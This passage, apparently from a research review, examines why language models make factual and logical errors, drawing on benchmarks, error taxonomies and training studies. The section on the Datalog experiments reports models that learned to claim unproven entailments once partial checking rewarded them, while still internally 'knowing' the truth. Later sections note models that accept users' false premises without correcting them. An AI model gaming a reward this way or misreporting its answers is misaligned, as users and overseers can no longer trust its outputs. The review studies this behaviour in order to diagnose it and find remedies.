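*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation of how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and are right 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts earn 0.3 more than this on average and flawed attempts earn 0.3 less, so training favours sound reasoning even though no one checks the steps.

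The advantage disappears if a shortcut gives the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. The paper acknowledges that a bias from pretraining may lead a model to the right answer by coincidence. For example, a model that judged arguments by whether their conclusions were believable would earn almost full reward if nearly all the valid arguments in its training problems had true conclusions and nearly all the invalid ones had false conclusions.

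Rewarding models when only some of their answers are checked can make logical errors more common. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on problems in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If a model said that the statement didn't follow, it had to list everything that did, and a program checked the list. But models were also rewarded for saying that the statement followed, even if they gave no valid proof. When this reward was high enough, models said that the statement followed on most or nearly all of the problems where it didn't.

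To find out how much the check mattered, the researchers compared it with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rewards started slightly below the threshold, at *pr*/*b* = 0.95. In all four runs with the real check, the models became less honest at first but then recovered, and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of the problems where the statement didn't follow. Honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery. Only the real check gave models more reward as their supporting lists improved.

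After the collapse, a simple classifier could still use the activations of one set of models to identify which statements followed, so the models retained this information internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that this kind of training mainly changes a model's final outputs, not its internal representation of arithmetic reasoning errors.

In logic tasks, developers can also remedy the problem by rewarding only verdicts that come with a valid proof or list. Models trained this way remained at least 90% honest throughout. The same method doesn't work for every task. For example, no set of tests proves a program correct.

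### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Two studies from 2025 disagreed about whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, hallucinate more than other models. Li and Ng found that reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable non-reasoning models. Yao, Liu and colleagues, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the result depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the two models' scores in each study, where higher is better.

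| Test | Study | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA (choosing the true answer of two) | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA (a Chinese hallucination test) | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| SimpleQA (recalling harder facts) | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
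| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | Li and Ng | 90.2% | 97.3% |

The studies used the same models, so their results must differ mostly because of the tests. R1 recalled more facts but did worse on questions that were likely to prompt a misconception or that included a tempting false answer. It was also much better at mathematics, so on Li and Ng's tests a larger share of its failures were errors of fact rather than reasoning. On Yao and colleagues' tests, its factual accuracy and reasoning both improved.

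HaluEval-QA may exaggerate the problem. Guessing between two answers should give a score of about 50%, but several reasoning models scored far lower, including one at 11.6%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain such a low score. The models may have tended to choose the false answers, or many of their replies may have been incomplete or in the wrong format.

Li and Ng also examined 200 questions from this test that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. They traced most of R1's errors to an incorrect step in its reasoning. The next most common cause was a final answer that didn't match correct reasoning, which is a logical error. But an "incorrect step" could be either a false premise or a bad inference, so the analysis doesn't separate factual errors from logical ones. The sample also leaves out every question on which R1 did better than V3, so it can't show whether R1's reasoning was worse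 overall.

Only two of Li and Ng's six comparisons involved a reasoning model that was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four involved smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Yao and colleagues separated these kinds of training, as the table shows.

| Training for reasoning | Models | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
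| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The combination looks best, but the comparisons are uneven. Yao and colleagues used already released models that differed in much more than the order of training. They compared the models in the last two rows with base models, but three of the four in the first row with versions already tuned to follow instructions. One of those tuned versions was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on raised the model's TriviaQA score from 61.1% to 65.1%, but this doesn't measure the effect of training.

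As with PopQA, accuracy is an imperfect measure of factual error here, because some models repeated the same mistaken idea until they ran out of space and never gave an answer. This repetition appeared in 17.8% of SimpleQA failures for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and in 5.6% for a model that had both kinds of training.

Yao and colleagues also report that models with only one kind of training lose internal information about their own uncertainty. This claim is doubtful because nine of the ten scores they report from testing it are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

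One of the paper's examples shows how the two kinds of error can occur together. A model reasoned that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, and then answered "Fred Hager". The answer contradicts the reasoning, which is a logical error regardless of who the founder was. The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, so a reward based on that answer key would have reinforced a factual error.

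*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes the effect of the full training sequence as still debated.

Checking each step may reduce factual errors, but it requires a source to check against. Li and Ng rewarded sentences that Wikipedia passages supported and penalised those they contradicted, alongside ordinary training on mathematics. A Qwen base model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its MATH-500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains include the effect of rewarding correct answers, but the full method also outperformed training on final answers alone. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports fewer hallucinations after penalising unsupported steps, with no loss of correct answers.

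### Newer models

Figures from 2026 suggest that strong models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including refusals, so a model can get a low rate by seldom answering. In September 2026, the company listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without reasoning.

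Claude Fable 5.1, with reasoning at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy at 67%. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 43. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined most of the remaining 9%. When it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one roughly three quarters of the time.

That is what the rewarded-guessing explanation predicts, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. The rankings also don't show whether reasoning helps, because they mix different models. In March 2026, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates listed by Artificial Analysis were all Claude models, two with reasoning on and one with it off.

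The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. These cases help find known problems, but they leave out the errors that users are most likely to miss.

### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to the relevant comparison because it scores the facts in a chain of thought separately from the chain's progress towards the answer. The researchers trained models with 7 billion weights on medicine and mathematics, using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, then used GPT-4o to divide the models' reasoning into steps.

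Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose factual content agrees with medical textbooks, again as judged by GPT-4o. The other measure, information gain, tracks how much each step helps a separate model predict the correct answer. It uses perplexity, a number that falls towards 1 as the correct answer becomes more probable:

information gain = average of (perplexity before a step − perplexity after it).

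If perplexity falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1.5, the two gains are 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

The table shows average results for a Qwen base model in medicine and a related Qwen model in mathematics. The researchers didn't calculate a Knowledge Index for mathematics.

| | Before training | Fine-tuning alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Index, medicine | 49.7 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
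| Information gain, medicine | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Information gain, mathematics | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Correct answers, mathematics | 40.5% | 51.9% | 61.7% |

The paper reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the Knowledge Index by 12.4 points, but the averages in the table differ by only 10.5. The smaller figure means that the share of steps that disagreed with the textbooks fell by about a fifth. The training questions had known answers, and another model judged whether each reply matched. Rewarding correct final answers can therefore reduce factual errors, at least where an answer key exists.

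Reinforcement learning probably added few new facts, but the researchers argue that it steered models away from reasoning that contained false claims. In one case, about a patient who had lost hearing after chemotherapy, a fine-tuned model incorrectly chose the drug carboplatin and described its mechanism wrongly, while a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning correctly chose cisplatin. This fits the view that many factual errors come from poor recall of stored facts. However, reinforcement learning lowered the Knowledge Index from 56.5 to 54.3 in a model previously fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and then on medical examples.

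Information gain is a much weaker guide to logical errors. An invalid step can score well if it points towards the right answer, and a valid step from a false premise can score badly. The score also depends on length, because the intermediate values cancel when the gains are added up, so it equals the total fall in perplexity divided by the number of steps. A model that takes twice as many steps to become equally sure gets half the score, even if every step is valid. The drop after fine-tuning may therefore reflect wordier reasoning, which the researchers also observed, more than worse logic.

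## Counting and sorting the errors models make

Several research teams have sorted models' mistakes by type. Their counts can show which errors are common in a particular task, but not which kind is more common overall, because logic puzzles mostly produce logical errors and trivia questions mostly produce factual ones. Some mistakes are also hard to sort, because a model may know a fact but fail to use it, or one error may cause another.

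### Errors in long chains of thought

He and colleagues had people label errors in 1,236 long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The labellers had master's degrees or doctorates in various subjects. They went through each chain section by section, and in every faulty section they marked the first wrong step, explained the mistake and corrected it. The researchers then sorted the mistakes into eight broad kinds and 23 narrower ones. The table shows the most common kinds in each subject, as shares of all errors.

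| Subject | Most common kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning 25.3%, understanding 15.7%, calculation 15.4% |
| Programming | Reasoning 21.5%, formal 16.7%, understanding 12.6% |
| Physics, chemistry and biology | Understanding 20.4%, knowledge 17.3%, reasoning 17.3% |
| General reasoning | Reasoning 43%, understanding 19% |

The "reasoning" category most closely matches logical errors, and "knowledge" most closely matches factual errors. Knowledge errors were among the most common kinds only in the sciences, where the questions require more specialist facts. "Understanding" errors are harder to classify. A model that misreports the question makes a factual error about the user's text, but one that misunderstands a concept might then state a falsehood or draw a bad inference.

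These figures are shares of errors, not error rates per opportunity. Before labelling, the researchers used automatic checks to select chains that probably contained mistakes, so the sample can't show how often models make them.

### Errors in logic puzzles

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 922 questions about 195 long puzzles in Chinese. Students wrote short puzzles, AI agents made them harder, and logic software worked out the answers from formal translations of the text. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 92.6% of the questions correctly but got every question right on only 77.6% of the puzzles.

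Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then sorted the wrong answers into nine categories. The table shows four of these categories as shares of each model's errors.

| Model | Missed a valid case | Added an invalid case | Misread a rule or condition | Wrote the final answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6% | 27.1% | 20.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 11.8% | 26.2% | 3.2% |
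| Kimi K3 | 49.7% | 13.8% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.6% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.4% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% | 2.6% |

Missed and added cases together made up 50–64% of each model's errors. Suppose the rules of a puzzle allow either Ann or Bo to have the key, and a model concludes that Ann has it. The model has missed the case where Bo has the key, so its conclusion doesn't follow from the rules. If the rules exclude Bo and the model still lists Bo as a possibility, it has added a case. Both are logical errors, as long as the model read the rules correctly.

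All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol missed cases at least twice as often as they added extra ones. This suggests that these models rule out possibilities too early, as people do in the problem about Mary's ace.

Misreading a rule is closer to a factual error, because the model gets the user's text wrong. The nine categories don't include false statements about the outside world, since the puzzles supply everything a solver needs. This design makes logical errors almost certain to dominate.

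The number of errors a model makes depends as much on the difficulty of the problems as on their subject. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 problems in a sample from the older ZebraLogic set. On a harder set of 100 *HyperLogic* puzzles, no model answered more than 16% correctly without tools.

### Mistakes in the labels

Accurate error counts depend on accurate labels, and models are unreliable at spotting errors in reasoning. To measure this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, had GPT-5.4 screen chains of thought for existing mistakes and then insert errors of known types. After people checked the results, 130 chains remained, and five other models looked for the errors in them.

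The strongest of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 67% of the knowledge errors but only 48% of the logical errors. The published scores imply that the chains contained 21 knowledge errors and 85 logical errors, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 22 and 51, including false alarms. Its labels would therefore make logical errors appear a little over twice as common as knowledge errors, when they were four times as common. All five models reported too few logical errors, while four of them reported about the right number of knowledge errors.

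The sample of knowledge errors is small, and inserted errors may differ from natural ones. The labelling in *HyperLogic* was also easier, because the labeller already knew which answers were wrong and only had to say why. Still, the result suggests that models may undercount logical errors.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of the translations into formal logic in FOLIO, a popular logic benchmark. Correcting the answers changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

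### How the task determines the result

*HalluGuard* reports the most lopsided counts. It attributes 88.9% of 3,499 errors on a set of instruction-following tasks to logical errors and the other 11.1% to factual errors. On MATH-500, it attributes 1,946 of 1,985 errors to reasoning. (It reports 19 factual errors, but the total implies 39.) The MATH-500 result is unsurprising because mathematics problems require few recalled facts.

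Trivia tests give the opposite result. Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 24% of the questions on AA-Omniscience incorrectly, and nearly all of those errors will be factual because the questions require little besides recall. Benchmark designers can raise either error rate by choosing more obscure facts or longer puzzles, so comparing this 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on ZebraLogic doesn't show that leading models are good at logic and bad at facts.

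Long professional answers would make a fairer test, because they need both facts and arguments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent in 189 language model answers, and classed 66.9% of the mentions of precedents and 14.8% of the mentions of laws as hallucinations. Few studies report such error rates per opportunity. These rates fit the sparse-fact explanation if the average precedent appears in fewer texts than the average article of a legal code. But the check covered only citations, so it gives no comparable error rate for the legal arguments built on them.

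Categories of legal mistakes don't always separate factual errors from logical ones. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which sorts the mistakes of AI agents doing legal work, has a clear category for invented sources, such as "Article 1300" of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. But another category covers real sources that a model either describes inaccurately or applies to the wrong case. Misdescribing an article is a factual error, while applying a correctly described article to the wrong case is a logical one. A total for that category wouldn't show which kind was more common.

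Choosing the right labellers can make factual errors easier to identify. The error types in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) come from researchers who judged answers about their own papers, and few people are better placed to notice when an answer misstates a paper's findings.

### Facts that a model knows but does not use

A wrong answer to a factual question can look like a gap in knowledge even when the model has learned the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues built the TrapQA test to detect such cases. They searched 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages for pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, they used Gemini to write a description that fitted both scientists and add one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

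One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had received the prize. The table shows how often each model, without web access, chose the wrong scientist.

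| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Share of wrong choices made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53% |
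| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the wrong choices came from models that answered both of the separate questions correctly. Lucky guesses explain little of this. A model answering by coin toss would get both questions wrong as often as both right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low reasoning got both right for 2,233 pairs and both wrong for only 25.

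When the researchers put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but they often failed to recall the deciding fact while answering a question that didn't ask for it directly. This supports the view of Calderon and colleagues that recall is a bigger problem than storage.

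Hu and colleagues call the failure "inference misalignment", but the models gave only a name, so the test can't show that they reasoned badly. The error would have been factual if a model had written that Einstein never received the prize, and logical if it had written that he did and then chosen him anyway. A scorer who sees only the name would record a false identification, which is a factual error.

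The error rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose scientists who were easy to mix up, and developers have since released stronger models. Gemini's rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

### Everyday questions with a tempting answer

The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions modelled on cases like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where walking is the tempting answer but the car has to be there. In one question, a user has a blank key for a mower's fuel cap, and maintenance staff are waiting at the bay to read the mower's serial plate and try the blank in the cap. The model must choose whether the user should drive the mower to the bay or walk there without it. Gemini chose the wrong action in 3.6% of the 500 cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, in 36.4%.

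These mistakes are more likely to be logical errors, because the question contains the deciding information. In the mower example, the staff can't read the serial plate because the mower isn't there. Some of the recorded errors may only be differences of judgement, though, because some official answers are debatable. In another question, the user wants to tell a projection operator, who is running live supertitles at a theatre, that a spare cable is under the console. The official answer is to send a chat message rather than walk over, but a person could reasonably disagree.

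### The frequency model behind TrapQA

Hu and colleagues attribute both sets of errors to competing associations in the training text. In simplified form, their main result is

probability of tempting answer ÷ probability of right answer ≳ frequency of tempting association ÷ frequency of right association.

If the text linked short distances with walking 20 times as often as it linked car washes with bringing a car, the model would be at least about 20 times as likely to recommend walking.

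This depends on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two answers. If that assumption held exactly, a model would always choose the more common association, but every model in TrapQA got most of the questions right.

The researchers also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can shift the odds by a limited amount. For example, if the prompt favoured driving by 10 to 1, a 20-to-1 advantage for walking in the training text would still leave walking twice as likely.

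No one has tested the model directly, because Hu and colleagues couldn't see the training text to count the associations. Their check on fame came closest to a test, and its results went against the simplest version of the model. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but in every setting the language models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 on high reasoning, for instance, got 8.2% of those questions wrong and 13.5% of the others.

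### Errors that cause other errors

One mistake can make everything after it false. *HalluGuard* gives the example of John, who saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a $12 toy. He has 3 × 28 − 12 = $72 left, but a model turned "4 weeks" into "40 days", calculated 3 × 40 = 120, and answered $108.

Three of the model's figures are wrong, but it made only one error, which was to take four weeks as 40 days. The multiplication and the subtraction both follow from that premise. One scorer might classify the error as an arithmetic slip, and another as a false statement about the length of four weeks.

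*HalluGuard* tries to score the two sources of error separately. It represents the meaning of each answer as a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. The analysis then starts from the fact that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

distance from right answer to this answer ≤ distance from right answer to average answer + distance from average answer to this answer.

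The "average answer" is the average over all the replies the model might have written. The researchers attribute the distance between the right answer and the average to flaws in what the model learned, and the distance between the average and the actual answer to unstable reasoning. In the savings example, their score links the switch to 40 days mainly with flawed knowledge, and the growing error afterward with reasoning, even though the later steps were valid.

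The split between flawed knowledge and unstable reasoning is really a split between consistent and variable errors. If a model commits the same fallacy every time, its average answer is far from the right one, so the fallacy would count as flawed knowledge. A model that guesses a different birthday each time gives answers that vary widely around their average, so much of its ignorance would count as unstable reasoning.

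The two parts of the score behave differently across tasks. The knowledge part had a correlation of 0.84 with SQuAD, a reading test, and 0.42 with MATH-500, while the reasoning part had a correlation of 0.39 with SQuAD and 0.88 with MATH-500. This is evidence of a difference between tasks, but it doesn't show that the score can tell factual errors from logical ones within a single answer.

The false premise may also come from the user. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added wrong equations to 400 mathematics questions and measured each model's accuracy on the questions it could otherwise answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 85.6%, and the largest Llama 3.2 model's fell from 96.4% to 56.7%. Telling the models to correct any misinformation raised these scores only to 88.2% and 69.1%.

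The models could evidently solve the problems, but by default they tried to correct the user in only 14.5% of cases. Training GPT-4o-mini on examples that corrected the false equation in the first step brought its accuracy back up to 95.7%. These are older models, and newer ones may resist users' errors better. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises the same concern about people who represent themselves in court, since a model may base its answer on their mistaken ideas about the law.

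A bad inference can also produce a false statement. In another *HalluGuard* example, a model summarised a policy document in which an exception for security audits applied only to certain types of log. It began accurately, then wrongly merged two distant sections, generalised too far, and stated a rule that wasn't in the document. Someone comparing the summary with the document would record the false rule as a factual error, but someone following the model's reasoning would record the faulty generalisation as a logical error and the false rule as its result.

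### Correct steps and a wrong answer

A model can also get every step right and still give the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models chains of true-or-false operations, some with invented names. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. Each prompt defined the operation, so the models didn't need to know it in advance.

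Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong answer to 31 of 450 problems with seven operations. In all 31, every written step was correct. The researchers repeated the test with 300 new problems and found 34 more cases. In each one, the model worked out that the last step was "true" and then answered "false". When they showed the 31 faulty answers to Claude in new conversations and asked for the value in the last step, it read the value correctly every time.

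These are logical errors in the sense that the output contradicts itself. Unlike the fallacies in logic tests, they occur after the model has reached the right conclusion, so they are more like copying mistakes. Their cause is unclear. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on "false" as uncertainty builds up over a long chain, but its accuracy recovered to at least 97.5% on chains of eight to ten operations. Prompting it to look up each step in the operation's definition eliminated the errors in a test of 300 problems.

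Such mistakes are probably too rare to change the balance between factual and logical errors much. The closest category in *HyperLogic*, answers with the right content but a wrongly written conclusion, made up only 2.6–5.5% of the newer models' errors.

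## Experiments that could separate the causes

Four experiments could help separate the causes of factual and logical errors. Each would change one factor at a time and measure both kinds of error. Researchers have run parts of each experiment, but the full versions are proposals.

| Experiment | What already exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched questions | Comparisons of real with invented names, and of facts in the prompt with facts learned in training | Making a model recall a conclusion in one version and derive it in the other |
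| Synthetic training text | Small models trained on text with varied repetition or varied errors | Varying facts and arguments independently in the same text |
| Planted errors | Training on flawed reasoning, with no raters | Comparing raters who have different kinds of help, for both kinds of error |
| Repeated testing | Small models tested throughout training | Measuring both error rates in one large model at every stage |

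### Matched questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model which country the town of Bressuire is in. The model has to recall the answer. In a second version, the prompt first states that Bressuire is in Deux-Sèvres and that Deux-Sèvres is in France, so the model can derive the answer. It could still recall the answer without using the premises, so the experiment needs invented places as a control.

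| | Recall | Derive |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Ask which country Bressuire is in | State that Bressuire is in Deux-Sèvres and Deux-Sèvres is in France, then ask |
| Invented names | Train the model on "Velspar is in Marrowen", then ask | State that Velspar is in Ostrund and Ostrund is in Marrowen, then ask |

The researcher would have the model write out its steps and would record wrong answers separately from refusals. A wrong country in the recall version is a factual error. In the derived version, it is a logical error if the model repeated the premises correctly and a factual error if it misstated them.

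The sparse-fact explanation predicts more recall errors for towns that training text seldom mentions, but little difference between towns when the model can derive the answer. The frequent-association explanation predicts errors in both recall and derivation when a town's name suggests a better-known place. For example, a model told that Toledo is in Ohio and Ohio is in the United States might still answer "Spain". To test the truth-validity explanation, the researcher would add false premises, such as "Deux-Sèvres is in Portugal". A model that treats truth as a sign of validity should tend to reject the conclusion that Bressuire is in Portugal but accept the matching conclusion about Velspar.

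If models copy human errors, their wrong answers should match common misconceptions, and their bad inferences should match common fallacies. These fallacies should persist when invented words replace real ones, as they did in Richardson and colleagues' problems about imaginary substances. The unnoticed-error and rewarded-guessing explanations concern later training, so testing them would mean giving a model the same questions before and after tuning. If tuning rewards guessing, the tuned model should be more likely than the untuned one to name a country for an invented town.

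Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran an experiment close to the one in the bottom row of the table. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One set contained premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model drew such conclusions much more reliably when the premises were in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Another set described fictional celebrities. Given a description, the model could almost always name the celebrity when the facts were in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first. A wrong answer from memory may therefore mean that the model learned the relevant facts but couldn't combine or reverse them.

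Invented words can themselves make reasoning harder for models. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, keeping details such as the order of events consistent. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, by as much as 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. When they failed, they seldom gave the answer from the real article, so they were not simply reciting it from memory.

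But some models lost at least as many points on questions whose answers the text stated outright as on questions that required reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on both kinds, while OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 9.3 points on the stated-answer questions and 8.1 on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may therefore make a text harder to read, whatever the question. A matched experiment should include stated-answer questions, subtract any loss on them, and attribute only the remaining loss to reasoning.

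How researchers make up words also matters. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning from rules with exceptions, generates its made-up words from the letter patterns of real text, then removes real words and unpronounceable ones. Invented facts also let researchers control how often a fact appears in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that this frequency is hard to estimate for real facts, even with full access to the data. That study asks a model both to produce an invented fact (the cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease) and to judge whether a proposed answer is right. Using both tasks would help show whether a model that can't produce a fact still recognises it.

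The derived version also has an advantage because its premises contain the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of models' errors on English questions with multi-token answers. Seeing "France" in the premises could help recall in a similar way. Researchers could mention the same list of countries in both versions, which would also stop a model from picking the only country in the prompt. Such shortcuts are easy to miss. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that a program could score 800 out of 800 on an early version of one deduction test by checking whether a word in the question had appeared in the premises.

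Both versions must also have the same reasoning setting, either on or off. *Thinking to Recall* compared the same models with reasoning on and off, which is a good way to measure how reasoning affects recall without changing what a model has stored.

Questions about obscure towns and two-step inferences cannot be matched for difficulty, so a researcher could reverse the result by choosing more famous towns or longer chains of premises. Plotting factual errors against how often each fact appeared in training, and logical errors against the number of steps, would be more informative than reporting a single comparison.

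### Small models trained on synthetic text

Researchers can train small models from scratch on text about an invented world, since they can't rerun a commercial model's pretraining with fewer fallacies in the text. A program would make up people, places and categories, and write statements and arguments about them. The researchers would vary how often facts repeat, the share of statements that are false, the share of arguments that are invalid, and how often valid arguments have true conclusions. Two settings for each of these four factors give 16 combinations, so training three models per combination would require 48 models.

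The tests would ask about facts from the text and about new arguments, with true and false conclusions for both valid and invalid ones.

| Change to the training text | Explanation it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts repeat less often | Sparse-fact | More factual errors, little change in logical ones |
| More statements are false | Copied-error | More factual errors, matching the false statements |
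| More arguments are invalid | Copied-error | More logical errors, of the same forms |
| Valid arguments have true conclusions more often | Truth-validity association | More logical errors where truth and validity disagree |
| Some facts become much more common than their rivals | Frequent-association | More errors of both kinds that favour the common fact |

The unnoticed-error and rewarded-guessing explanations predict no effect here unless the researchers add later training.

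These features are hard to vary independently. For example, adding valid arguments with false conclusions also adds false premises. The program could introduce the premises with "suppose that", but then the model might learn to treat arguments from suppositions differently from ordinary arguments. Arguments also repeat the facts they use, so the program would have to remove other mentions of those facts to keep the totals the same.

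Existing studies have varied some of these features separately. Miao and Kearns controlled how often film records repeated by drawing the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which most records get few copies and a few get many. They had also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions, but these put most counts near the average and gave too narrow a range of singleton rates.

Krestnikov trained models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and found that the choice of measurement can make a model appear to prefer the truth. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each error. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, even though the model has no preference for truth.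 With random errors, the model that gave correct solutions 59% of the combined probability rated the correct solution more probable in 87.4% of pairs containing one correct solution and one error.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible errors but varied how errors were selected from it for the training text. When the selection was random, correct solutions had 55–57% of the probability in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that a model could learn to predict it, correct solutions had only 43–45%. This may mean that predictable errors are easier to copy, or only that the models became less sure of the correct solutions. The two kinds of text also contained different problems. An experiment that varied the share of false statements would have to keep their predictability constant to avoid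 mixing the effects of the two.

Errors in reasoning steps may have little effect until their rate passes a threshold. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around at 97, like the hours on a clock. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19 and then 96. They put random numbers into the problem in some examples and into the intermediate step in others, and varied the two error rates separately. To test whether a trained model used its intermediate step, they changed a number in that step and checked whether the answer changed.

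When few of the intermediate steps in the training text were wrong, the models used the steps they wrote. Above a certain share of wrong steps, the models largely ignored their written steps and worked out the answer directly from the sum. This threshold depended on how often the original sum was also wrong. An experiment that tests only two shares of invalid arguments could easily miss a threshold like this.

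No experiment in this group tests the truth-validity explanation, but a test could build on *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025). They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later developed an internal distinction between true and false. Researchers could add arguments to such text and vary how often the valid ones had true conclusions. If the conjecture by Bertolazzi and colleagues is right, truth and validity should become harder for the model to tell apart as the share of valid arguments with true conclusions rises.

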